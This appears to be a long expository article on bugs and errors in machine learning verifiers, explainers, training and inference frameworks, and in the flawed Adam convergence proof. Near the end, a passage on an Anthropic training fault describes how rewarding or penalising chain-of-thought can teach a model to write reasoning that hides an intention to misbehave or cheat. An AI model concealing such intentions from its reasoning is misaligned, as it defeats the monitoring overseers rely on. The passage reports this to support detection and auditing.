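# Implementation bugs and the verification of machine learning systems and explanations

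## Models, explanations and what it means for them to be correct

Machine learning builds programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing out their rules. The resulting program is called a model. A bank might use one to decide loan applications, and a carmaker might use one to detect pedestrians. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a model has a stated property for every input in a given set, for instance that no tiny change to a particular photograph alters its label. An explainer is a program that computes an explanation of a single prediction, such as which entries on a loan application were enough to determine the decision.

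All of these are software, so they can have bugs. *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*, a paper about proving explanation algorithms correct, says that the checking tools are error-prone because they are complex. A verifier with a bug is arguably worse than no verifier, because people will rely on its answer. But we can only call an answer wrong if we have defined the right answer exactly, and for machine learning that definition takes some work.

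### Classifiers and neural networks

A classifier takes an input made of features (an applicant's income, the brightness of a pixel) and returns one class from a finite list. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, numbers the features 1 to m and gives each a domain of possible values. The feature space F is the set of all combinations of these values, and the classifier is a function κ from F to the set of classes. An instance is an input v = (v₁, …, vₘ) together with its predicted class κ(v).

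This classifier is small enough to check by hand. An applicant has three features, each 0 or 1: a steady income (x₁), a property (x₂) and a guarantor (x₃). The class is 1 ("approve") if x₁ is 1 and at least one of x₂ and x₃ is 1, and 0 otherwise.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
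| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Many real classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Learning to Split* (2025) gives a toy network with two inputs and the output −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For the input (0.3, 0.7), the first unit yields 0.6, the second receives −0.4 and yields 0, and the network's output is −0.6.

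The loan classifier needs only one unit. It computes ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2.5) and approves the loan if the result is above zero. An applicant with an income and a property scores 2 + 1 − 2.5 = 0.5 and is approved. An applicant with only an income gets −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0, so the loan is rejected. The same happens to an applicant with a property and a guarantor but no income.

Those four weights were easy to choose by hand. A real network may have billions, and a training program adjusts them step by step until the outputs fit a collection of examples. When the model is run after training, the weights no longer change, and the software only computes the function they define. A bug in training can produce weights that define the wrong function, even if the software that runs the model computes that function correctly. That software can also have bugs of its own, which can make the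 outputs wrong even when the weights are good.

### Specifications, tests and proofs

A specification is an exact statement of what a program or model must do. Writing one is easy for a program that sorts a list but close to hopeless for a pedestrian detector, because nobody can define mathematically which arrays of pixels contain a pedestrian. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) describe neural networks as programs that emerge from data, with no human direction on how to do the computation, so there is also no written rule to check the network against.

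Researchers therefore specify narrower properties. A property usually consists of a precondition P on the input and a postcondition Q on the output. The network f satisfies the property if Q(f(x)) holds for every input x where P(x) holds. An input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q is a counterexample. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, is a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Cordeiro and colleagues recount that the engineers who designed the collision avoidance software wrote nine properties for it. One requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and getting closer.

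For image classifiers, the standard property is local robustness. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states it for an image x₀ and a small number ε: every image whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε must receive the same label as x₀. This property is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct, since a network that labels every image "cat" is also perfectly robust.

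One way to check such a property is to test the program, which means running it on some inputs and looking at the results. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1972 that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the remark, describes an exception he knew of. If a function has finitely many inputs, testing them all amounts to a proof. The loan classifier has only eight possible inputs, so eight tests are enough. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades each, has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible values, so only a mathematical argument can cover every case.

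Verifiers are designed to produce such arguments. A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every stated property that is true. Neither property is worth much alone. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) let a verifier return "true", "false" or "unknown". A program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Szász and colleagues point out that a program that searches for counterexamples and returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete, because a true property has no counterexamples. Soundness matters more for safety, because an unsound verifier can certify a dangerous network, while an incomplete one wastes effort.

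Much of the reasoning in these tools consists of checking whether a formula can be true. A SAT solver does this for formulas built from true/false variables with "and", "or" and "not". The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every case, but according to Marques-Silva, modern solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables. An SMT solver also handles formulas that contain, for example, arithmetic over integers or real numbers, which is needed to express the weighted sums in a network. To prove a property, one writes its violation as a formula and runs the solver on it. If the solver returns "satisfiable", it has found a counterexample, and if it returns "unsatisfiable", none exists and the property holds.

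In a proof assistant such as Lean or Coq (now Rocq), a person states a theorem and supplies a proof, with some automated help, and the machine checks it. *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (2020) describes Lean as both a programming language and a foundation for mathematics, so a developer can use it to write a program and prove theorems about it. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017) describes a method in which developers state a theorem that defines what "error-free" means for their code, then try to prove it, and find bugs where the proof fails. But a proof assistant keeps out unjustified claims only if its own code implements the logic correctly, as *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* (2023) notes.

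### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Explanations also need a specification, and the most popular explainers, including LIME and SHAP, lack one. These two score the importance of each feature without using the model's internals, and they don't guarantee that the result is true of the model. Marques-Silva mentions an explanation of a declined loan application that also fitted an approved one, so it did not explain why the bank declined the loan.

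Logic-based explanation starts from exact definitions instead. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, gives them in what is now their standard form. Fix an instance v. A set X of features is a weak abductive explanation if

∀x ∈ F: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X) → κ(x) = κ(v).

A set of features X is a weak abductive explanation if the prediction stays the same whenever the features in X keep their values, whatever values the other features take. An abductive explanation, which answers "Why this prediction?", is a weak abductive explanation from which no feature can be removed without breaking this guarantee.

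A contrastive explanation answers "Why not another one?" A set Y of features is a weak contrastive explanation if

∃x ∈ F: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i outside Y) and κ(x) ≠ κ(v).

So changing only features in Y can change the prediction. Again, the word "weak" falls away when no smaller set inside Y would do.

The loan classifier approves the applicant (1, 1, 1). The set {1, 2} is an abductive explanation for this decision because an applicant with an income and a property is approved with or without a guarantor, and neither feature is sufficient alone. The applicant (1, 0, 0) has an income and (0, 1, 1) has a property, but both belong to class 0. By the same reasoning, {1, 3} is also an abductive explanation. The set {2, 3} is not, because (0, 1, 1) has both a property and a guarantor but belongs to class 0.

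Taking away the income alone turns the approval into a refusal, so {1} is a contrastive explanation. Taking away only the property leaves (1, 0, 1), and taking away only the guarantor leaves (1, 1, 0), both of which are still approvals. Taking away both the property and the guarantor gives (1, 0, 0), a refusal, so {2, 3} is the second contrastive explanation. "Minimal" here means that every feature in the set is needed, not that the set is the smallest available, so a set of one feature and a set of two can both qualify.

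The two families, one containing {1, 2} and {1, 3} and the other containing {1} and {2, 3}, determine each other. A hitting set of a family is a set that shares at least one element with every member of the family, and it is minimal if removing any element stops it from being a hitting set. To hit both {1} and {2, 3}, a set must contain 1 and either 2 or 3, so the minimal hitting sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. To hit both {1, 2} and {1, 3}, a set must contain either 1 or both 2 and 3, so the minimal hitting sets are {1} and {2, 3}. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the abductive explanations of any instance are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. They built on Raymond Reiter's work from the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems.

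If a set of features X does not guarantee the prediction, then some input agrees with the instance on X but gets a different class. That input changes only features outside X, so some contrastive explanation shares no feature with X. Conversely, if some contrastive explanation shares no feature with X, then changing the features in that explanation can alter the class while the features in X stay fixed, so X does not guarantee the prediction. The sets that guarantee the prediction are therefore the same as the sets that contain a feature from every contrastive explanation, and the minimal ones are the same too. The same argument works with the roles exchanged.

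These definitions can remove many unnecessary features from an explanation. This applies even to decision trees, which classify by testing one feature after another and so seem to explain each prediction by the path taken. In a tree for tic-tac-toe positions in Marques-Silva's 2022 survey, the path for one instance tests five features, although two of them already fix the prediction. The definitions also extend to models that output a number. For these, Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, replaces "the same class" with "within a chosen distance δ of the original output".

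A correct explanation does not improve the model. If a bank's classifier is unfair, it remains unfair even if the explanation is correct.

### Representation, algorithm and implementation

Suppose an explainer reports that {1, 2} guarantees the approval. For the applicant, this is a claim about the model the bank runs, but errors can occur in any of three layers between that model and the report.

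The representation consists of the formal object that stands for the deployed model and the formal statement of what is to be shown about it. Szász and colleagues describe an error in the representation, in which verifiers treat the network as computing with exact real numbers although the deployed network rounds its results. File formats can also cause problems. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), ONNX, the standard format for handing networks to verifiers, has no formal semantics, meaning no mathematical definition of what an ONNX file computes.

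The algorithm is the procedure as described mathematically, before anyone programs it. Even well-known algorithms can be wrong. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) cites a paper titled *A correction to the algorithm in Reiter's theory of diagnosis*, and the duality theorem came from that same theory.

The implementation is the code that carries out the algorithm, along with its libraries, compiler and hardware. PyXAI is a library for explaining tree-based models. In *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*, its developers acknowledge that their code mishandled tied votes among the trees of a forest and so sometimes gave incorrect explanations. They attribute many of the other reported errors to a different definition of "explanation". If they are right, that part of the dispute is about the representation.

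A guarantee about the deployed model needs all three layers. The loan classifier shows how a single mistake can invalidate that guarantee. One simple way to find an abductive explanation is to start with all the features and go through them one by one, dropping each only if the remaining features still guarantee the prediction.

Suppose first that the algorithm and the code are right, but whoever translated the network into logic copied the bias as −1.5 instead of −2.5. The formula now describes a classifier that approves anyone with an income, and the explainer can correctly report {1} as an abductive explanation of the wrong function. Now suppose the translation is right, but the algorithm tests each feature against the full set instead of the features that remain. Features 2 and 3 can each be dropped safely while the other is present, so the algorithm drops both and returns {1}. Finally,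 suppose the translation and the algorithm are right, but the code treats a solver timeout as proof that no counterexample exists. If the solver times out on the last difficult query, the code also returns {1}.

In each case two layers are sound, yet the applicant is told that a steady income alone was enough. Nothing crashes, and {1} looks like a better explanation than the true ones because it is shorter. Checking the explainer's answers against each other may not reveal the error either. The miscopied bias swaps the two families of explanations, so the abductive ones come out as {1} and {2, 3} and the contrastive ones as {1, 2} and {1, 3}, which still satisfy the duality theorem. Running the deployed network on the input (1, 0, 0) does expose the error, because the network refuses the loan.

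## Bugs in the software that trains and runs models

The loan classifier fits on one line, so anyone can check it by reading the code. A large language model depends on far more software. During training, the model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the software measures the error in each prediction as a number, the loss. A framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow then computes the gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to lower the loss. When a model is too big for one graphics processor (GPU), a distributed framework such as DeepSpeed or Megatron-LM spreads the work over many. After training, an inference engine runs the model for users.

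The software that trains and runs models is made up of components that different teams write and release on their own schedules. A component that passes its own tests can still fail when combined with the others. Together, these components make up the implementation, and bugs in it can make a correct algorithm give wrong results.

### What the bug studies counted

Researchers usually study these bugs by reading public issue trackers, where users report problems and developers discuss fixes. The early work dealt with TensorFlow and Keras, a simpler library that runs on top of TensorFlow. *TFCheck* (2019) presented a library that checks a TensorFlow program while it trains. Its test cases were four buggy programs from an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, seven programs with planted faults, and four that imitated known problems. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022)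 presented a debugger whose rules came from earlier fault studies and from programmers' questions on Stack Overflow. Tambon and colleagues studied silent bugs in Keras and TensorFlow. According to *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026), they traced the bugs' effects on users, their root causes and the faulty components.

In 2023, Chen and colleagues examined 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep-learning frameworks and found that 24.3% produced incorrect results without causing a crash (cited in Wen, Wang and colleagues, *Plumbline*, 2026).

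By 2025 researchers had turned to the software behind large language models. In *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) collected 308 bugs from DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI. They used only closed reports that were labelled "bug" and linked to an accepted code change. Two researchers then sorted the reports by symptom and cause, and a third settled disagreements. The sorting takes judgement. In the first round of formal labelling, the first two researchers' agreement score was only 0.5, where 1 is perfect, and it passed 0.9 after they clarified the criteria.

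The three most common symptoms were crashes, incorrect functionality and failures to build the software. "Incorrect functionality" means that the program runs normally but produces the wrong output. For example, a Colossal-AI data loader kept feeding the same prompts to the model, and DeepSpeed gave different answers to identical inputs even with a fixed random seed. The leading causes were misuse of programming interfaces, incorrect implementation, configuration errors and missing checks on inputs. Almost every cause could produce any of the common symptoms, so it is hard to locate a fault from its symptom alone.

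Yu and colleagues also found that 48% of the fixes changed ten lines of code or fewer, but a small fix doesn't mean that the bug was easy to find. About 6% of the reports stayed open for more than a month and drew more than ten comments. The fix for DeepSpeed's inconsistent answers took about two weeks and 1,155 lines.

*A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) examined 849 reports from the same three frameworks and sorted them into 34 symptoms and 28 root causes. Of these reports, 423 (49.8%) concerned training and evaluation, 24.7% concerned installing and importing the software, and only 10.1% concerned inference. Within training and evaluation, the most common cause was misconfiguration (25.5%), followed by components that did not work together (18.9%). Unstable numerics or flawed algorithms accounted for 11.6%, and coding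 errors for 11.1%. Across the whole sample, the usual remedies were changing software versions or dependencies (37%) and adjusting the distributed features and communication settings (32%).

The main source on inference engines is *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, in which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. They drew a random sample for each engine from about 2,500 closed bug reports and discarded those that were not really bugs, which left 929. Crashes made up 65%, unexpected output 13%, features that failed to work 11%, abnormal performance 6%, hangs 4% and what they call silent errors 1%. The causes lay mostly in the engine's own functions (41%), its environment (29%) or its configuration (23%).

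### What a public tracker can and cannot show

The two studies of DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI used the same trackers but opposite selection rules. Yu and colleagues included only reports with a linked code change, while Ma and colleagues excluded those reports to focus on problems people meet when using the frameworks. This explains why Yu and colleagues found many small code fixes, and Ma and colleagues found many version conflicts and bad settings. Either study alone gives a skewed picture of what goes wrong.

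The counts can't be used to rank the frameworks either. Yu and colleagues have 168 bugs from DeepSpeed and nine from Megatron-LM, but the difference could reflect how many people use each framework, how willing they are to file reports or how developers label the reports. Errors in the release process, for example, appear only for Colossal-AI because DeepSpeed's developers label them differently and Megatron-LM had none on record. None of these studies can give a failure rate, because nobody counted the training runs that went well.

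Trackers probably undercount silent bugs the most, because someone has to notice a wrong result before reporting it, whereas a crash gives the user an error message to paste into a report. The 1% in the inference study also depends on how Liu and colleagues define "silent error". They include only internal anomalies that the engine fails to detect, such as a conversion tool writing a broken model file without a warning. Adding unexpected output, which can also occur without a crash or an error message, raises the share to about 14%.

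Wen and colleagues at Amazon searched for faults themselves instead of relying on bug reports. Their system, Plumbline, checks the training of newly released models. In September and October 2026 it found 61 problems across three frameworks and five models, of which 32 (52%) were silent. That isn't a general rate, since one would expect new models to have the most bugs. But the gap between 1% and 52% is a good reason to treat the share of silent bugs in a tracker as a lower bound.

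The number of failures is also a poor measure of how much computing time they waste. Wen and colleagues cite a study of 400 program failures on a Microsoft platform, where failures during model evaluation made up 24% of the total but used 81% of the GPU time. A fault that appears only after training can waste the whole run, rather than the seconds lost when a program fails on its first line.

The trackers do show that particular faults happen in software people use, which helps in deciding what to test. Among 102 inference bugs with bad output text, for instance, Liu and colleagues found garbled characters in 36% and repeated strings in 13%. A program can check for both without knowing the right answer.

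### Why silent bugs are hard to notice

A small averaging error shows how a training program can be wrong and still appear to work. Frameworks often process several small batches in turn and combine the results before changing the weights, because all the data would not fit in memory at once. Suppose the first batch contains one token with a loss of 4, and the second contains three tokens with a loss of 2 each. Wen and colleagues define the correct loss as the mean over all the tokens the model is supposed to learn to predict, which here is

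(4 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 2.5.

A programmer might instead take the mean of each batch and then average the two means:

(4 + 2) / 2 = 3.

The second formula gives the tokens unequal weights.

| Token | Batch | Loss | Weight in the correct mean | Weight in the mean of batch means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2 | Second | 2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 3 | Second | 2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 4 | Second | 2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

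The gradient has the same weights as the loss, so the lone token affects the model twice as much as it should, and each of the others two-thirds as much. The program doesn't crash, and the loss curve looks normal. If training halves the loss on every token, the correct mean falls from 2.5 to 1.25 and the wrong one falls from 3 to 1.5. The model still learns, but with too much emphasis on tokens from short batches. The two formulas agree when every batch has the same number of tokens, so a test on such batches won't find the bug.

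Training can also compensate for a fault, because the optimizer adjusts the weights to lower the loss the code computes, even when the code computes the wrong function. Wen and colleagues found an extreme case in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose layers contain 32 subnetworks called experts. The code that loaded the model swapped the rows and columns of a matrix in every expert. The matrices were square, so their shape stayed the same and no shape check could catch the error. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it fell as training went on, and the run passed Plumbline's own test for stable training. Anyone who knew the loss should start at 1.48 would have seen the problem immediately, but without that figure 17.08 would only have looked high.

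Other faults are even harder to detect. In GLM-5.3-Flash, the software left the token that ends a reply out of the loss, so the model learned the rest of each conversation normally but got no training in when to stop. In another run, the optimizer stored weights at such low precision that rounding erased small updates. Of the sampled weights that a step should have changed, 92% kept their old values, yet the loss looked normal. *TTrace* (2025) describes a faulty distributed training program whose loss curve stayed close to the correct one for many steps.

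The best-known case comes from BLOOM-176B, a language model that Hugging Face trained in 2022 on 384 GPUs over three and a half months. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the bug. Several GPUs held copies of the same small layers, which should have stayed identical. A bug in DeepSpeed applied gradient clipping, which limits the size of an update, to these layers on the first GPU only. The copies drifted apart without any error message or visible change in the loss. The developers noticed after ten days, while investigating something else, and needed nine more days to merge the copies and limit the damage. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, merging the mismatched copies after 4,000 steps raised the loss on test data by 4.67%.

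They also collected 88 silent training errors with known causes, which ranged from the user's own program to the chip. User code and frameworks accounted for 32% each, mathematical operations and hardware for 12% each, and compilers for 8%. They found many of these cases by searching for words such as "silent" and kept the well-documented ones, so the percentages don't measure how common silent errors are.

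Even a developer who suspects a bug may have no correct results to compare with. The loan classifier has known answers for all eight inputs, but nobody knows what the weights of a large model should be after 1,000 steps of training, since the only way to find out is to run the software being checked. Two correct runs can also differ slightly because of rounding and the order of operations, so a small discrepancy does not prove that there is a bug.

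### Testing without a known right answer

Differential testing can reveal bugs even when nobody knows the right result. It runs the same model on two backends, such as a CPU and a GPU or two different libraries. If the results differ by more than rounding can explain, at least one backend is wrong. Wen and colleagues list several tools of this kind, including CRADLE, from 2019, and NNSmith, which generates valid models to test compilers.

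The method can't find a fault that both versions share. If the averaging error is in code common to the CPU and GPU versions, both will compute a loss of 3 and the test will pass. This may be a serious limitation in practice. Wen and colleagues cite a result in which comparing CPU with GPU missed 30 of the 31 silent bugs that another tool, TransFuzz, had found.

Plumbline therefore compares a training framework with a more independent reference, usually the public Hugging Face code for the same model. The reference runs on a CPU at higher precision and handles one document at a time. Both programs perform one training step on the same data, and the check then computes the relative error of the gradient for each part of the model:

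s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖.

The relative error is ‖g − g_ref‖/‖g_ref‖, where g is the framework's gradient, g_ref is the reference gradient and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, some weights received eight times their proper gradient when eight GPUs shared the work, because the code summed the GPUs' contributions twice. For those weights g = 8g_ref, so the relative error is 7, which is easy to notice.

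Detecting smaller errors requires a threshold. *TTrace* derives one from a mathematical bound on rounding errors, while Wen and colleagues measure the noise. They compare two runs of the same recipe, and two runs of the reference at different precisions. A part of the model fails if its error exceeds four times the larger difference. Runs with no known defect stayed at or below 3.44 times the noise. The failed runs with known defects started at 4.35, but a run has to exceed 4 to fail, so these figures don't show how many defects stay under the threshold. The check also needs a reference, so the layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had no Hugging Face implementation at the time, could not be checked.

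Still, comparing each part of training with a trusted reference worked much better than watching the loss. Plumbline's comparisons were the first to reveal 29 of the 32 silent problems. The longer runs, which were checked only for following their recipe and training stably, were the first to reveal 21 problems, only one of them silent.

Mutation testing checks whether a program's tests can detect faults. A developer introduces a small fault into a working program and reruns the tests. If they all pass, the tests have a gap. For example, the fault might replace the correct average with the mean of batch means. A test would miss this fault if it used two batches of equal size, but would detect it with one token in one batch and three in the other. *torchtest2* (2026) uses mutation testing to compare checking tools for PyTorch, by injecting silent bugs into healthy models and recording which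 tools detect them. Plumbline uses the method within its own checks. Where a tolerance might hide a certain fault, the check injects that fault into a copy of its input and passes only if it detects the fault. The method's weakness is that someone has to choose the faults, so a tool can score perfectly and still miss other bugs.

A third approach is to monitor the training run for broken invariants, which are rules that should hold throughout training. For example, copies of the same layer should have equal weights, and an optimizer step should change the weights. Writing such rules by hand for every framework would be impractical, so Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, which infers them from the logs of example programs that are known to work. It also infers when each rule applies. The equal-weights rule, for instance, applies to copies of a layer but not to the pieces of a layer that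 the framework has split across GPUs.

Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real silent errors. It caught 18, each within one training step of the fault's first effect. Detectors that monitored loss, accuracy and similar signals together caught two, and a tool that checks array shapes caught one. For the BLOOM bug, TrainCheck could infer the relevant rule from a run on just two GPUs. In the reproduction, gradient clipping began in the second step and TrainCheck reported the mismatch in the third. Detecting the bug took ten days in the original run. TrainCheck also helped find six previously undiagnosed bugs.

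In one of the two misses, the software miscalculated the number of training steps and stopped early, although each step was correct. In the other, the bug was in the function that saves the model, which TrainCheck doesn't examine. TrainCheck also can't follow code in languages other than Python, or code that PyTorch has compiled for speed. The latter gap is unfortunate, since *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* describes compilers as understudied. And because TrainCheck records a short fingerprint of each array instead of its values, it can check whether two arrays are equal but not whether a number is slightly off. It would probably miss the averaging error, since the weights still change at every step and the copies still match.

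False alarms seem manageable. When TrainCheck learned from five or six examples, its false alarm rate stayed below 2% on programs with no known bugs. Rules inferred from one type of program mostly did no worse on other types. The exception was convolutional networks, the smallest programs in the test, where the rate rose from 0.65% to 2.62%. A low rate can still leave a developer with many alarms to sort through, because TrainCheck checks many rules at once. In one real investigation, using rules inferred from a single example, it reported 100 violations, of which only 52 were genuine. Jiang and colleagues say the other 48 were easy to dismiss, partly because many concerned operations that the model didn't use.

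### Faults that Anthropic has reported

Companies rarely publish details of faults in their own training and serving systems, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has done so several times. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which it published in September 2025, describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse during August and early September.

The first bug sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version that could take in much longer texts. It began on August 5 and affected about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. A routine change on August 29 in how the company spread traffic across servers made it worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of those requests. The second bug was a configuration error that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question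 in English might get a Thai word in the middle of the reply.

The third bug was a compiler fault. To choose the next token, the software has to find the most probable candidates, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this on Google's TPU chips. The fault sometimes made the method return completely wrong candidates, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until August 2025, when engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations had run beforehand and whether debugging tools were switched on.

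The same operation gave correct results on a CPU, so a differential test could have exposed the fault if it had run that operation with the right batch size. Anthropic's evaluations missed the fault, partly, the company says, because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A model's capability can therefore mask faults in the software that runs it, much as training can mask faults in the training software. Users noticed problems, but their reports were hard to interpret because the three bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms.

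A second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, followed in April 2026. The faults were in products such as its programming tool, Claude Code, not in the software that runs the model. Two of the three causes were deliberate changes that turned out badly: a lower default effort level and an instruction to write less. The third was a bug in code meant to save computation by deleting old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour away. The code instead deleted reasoning on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.

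The bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause. Afterwards it gave the faulty change to two of its models to review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 missed it. One bug is weak evidence, but it suggests that AI review may catch some bugs that the other checks miss.

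Also in April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed a fault in training. Before answering, Claude writes out its reasoning in a chain of thought (CoT), which can reveal an intention to misbehave. If training rewards or penalizes the CoT itself, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good and reveals less. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a critical commentary on the Alignment Forum, reports that a technical error passed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate, earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's reasoning to the reward function.

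Readers disagreed about how much harm this did. One commenter pointed out that the episodes came from areas such as office tasks and operating a computer, where the reward depends on whether the model finished the task, so its reasoning should not have affected the score. Another replied that a model grader would naturally mark down a stated intention to cheat. The first argument seems stronger for tasks with a purely mechanical check and the second for tasks that a model grades, but it is unclear from the public discussion how many episodes were of each type.

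The commentary estimates that the larger error could have been noticed in a few person-hours, for instance by reading 100 random inputs to the reward function. If 8% of inputs contain the fault, 100 independent samples would all miss it with probability 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. If only 0.01% of inputs contain a fault, the same audit would catch it less than 1% of the time. The commentary also proposes an automatic test that could cover far more cases. The test changes only the reasoning text in an episode, runs the reward function again and checks whether the score moves. This works without knowing the correct score, because the change should not affect it.

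## Errors in the algorithm or the definition

A program can do exactly what its developers intended and still give a wrong result if the method itself is flawed. Differential testing won't reveal such a flaw, since every correct implementation shares it.

### A false proof about the Adam optimizer

The best-known example in machine learning concerns Adam, the optimizer introduced by Kingma and Ba (2014). Heilman and Mohanty (2026) report in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* that it has been cited nearly 250,000 times, and they list BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 among the language models trained with Adam or its variant AdamW.

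The simplest optimizer, gradient descent, moves each weight against its gradient by an amount proportional to the gradient. Adam also adjusts the size of the move to the recent history of that weight. For a single weight x with gradient gₜ at step t, it keeps two running averages,

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ and vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²,

and then sets

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − αₜmₜ/√vₜ.

The settings β₁ and β₂ lie between 0 and 1 and control how slowly old gradients fade from the averages. In the theory, the step size αₜ shrinks over time. Dividing by √vₜ makes updates smaller for weights whose recent gradients were large. Practical versions add a small constant to the denominator and correct for the averages starting at zero, but neither change removes the problem described below.

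Kingma and Ba claimed a guarantee for Adam. At each step the optimizer picks a point xₜ, and only then learns the loss function fₜ for that step. The functions are convex, which rules out separate valleys where an optimizer could get stuck. The regret after T steps is the total loss minus the loss of the best fixed point in hindsight:

R(T) = Σ fₜ(xₜ) − minₓ Σ fₜ(x).

According to Kingma and Ba, the average regret R(T)/T goes to zero as long as the gradients and the distances between points stay bounded. So in the long run Adam would do as well, on average, as the best fixed point.

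The standard argument for such a guarantee adds up terms of the form (xₜ − x*)²Γₜ, where x* is the best fixed point and

Γₜ = √vₜ/αₜ − √vₜ₋₁/αₜ₋₁.

The proof then replaces every squared distance with the largest possible one, so that neighbouring terms cancel and the sum is easy to bound. But the replacement only gives an upper bound if Γₜ is never negative, because multiplying a negative number by something larger makes the result smaller. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) showed that Kingma and Ba had wrongly assumed that Γₜ is never negative. It is negative whenever αₜ/√vₜ grows, which happens when a large gradient fades from the average.

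They also gave a counterexample to the claim itself. The weight x must stay between −1 and 1, and the losses are straight lines with slopes that repeat in the pattern C, −1, −1, where C is greater than 2. Over three steps the losses add up to (C − 2)x, which is lowest at x = −1. They set β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²). For C = 3 this gives β₂ = 0.1, and once v settles into its cycle, the moves are as follows, in multiples of the step size.

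| Slope | √v | Adam's move | Gradient descent's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | −1.05 | −3 |
| −1 | 1.31 | +0.76 | +1 |
| −1 | 1.04 | +0.97 | +1 |
| Total | | +0.68 | −1 |

Adam divides the large gradient by roughly its own size, so it counts for little more than a small one, and the two small gradients together outweigh it. The weight drifts to +1, the worst point in the interval, and the average regret approaches 2/3 instead of 0. In the table, √v falls from 2.86 to 1.31 in one step while α hardly changes, so Γ is negative, contrary to the assumption.

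Their repair, AMSGrad, divides by the square root of the largest v so far. In the example, the denominator stays near 2.86 and the moves become −1.05, +0.35 and +0.35, which together move in the right direction. Reddi and colleagues also described AdamNC, in which β₂ rises towards 1 so that v can become a plain average of all past squared gradients. They ran both Adam and AMSGrad on a similar problem with realistic settings (β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.99), where the slope was 1010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise. Adam went to +1 and AMSGrad to −1.

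The convergence proof for AMSGrad, the repaired version of Adam, was also faulty. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found that it treated certain settings as equal when they are not, as the original Adam proof had. They supplied a new proof and another variant, AdamX. By then, other researchers had relied on Kingma and Ba's original result. *Neural Taylor Approximations* (2016), for instance, restates it as a theorem under the heading "Adam has no-regret".

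### When Adam does converge

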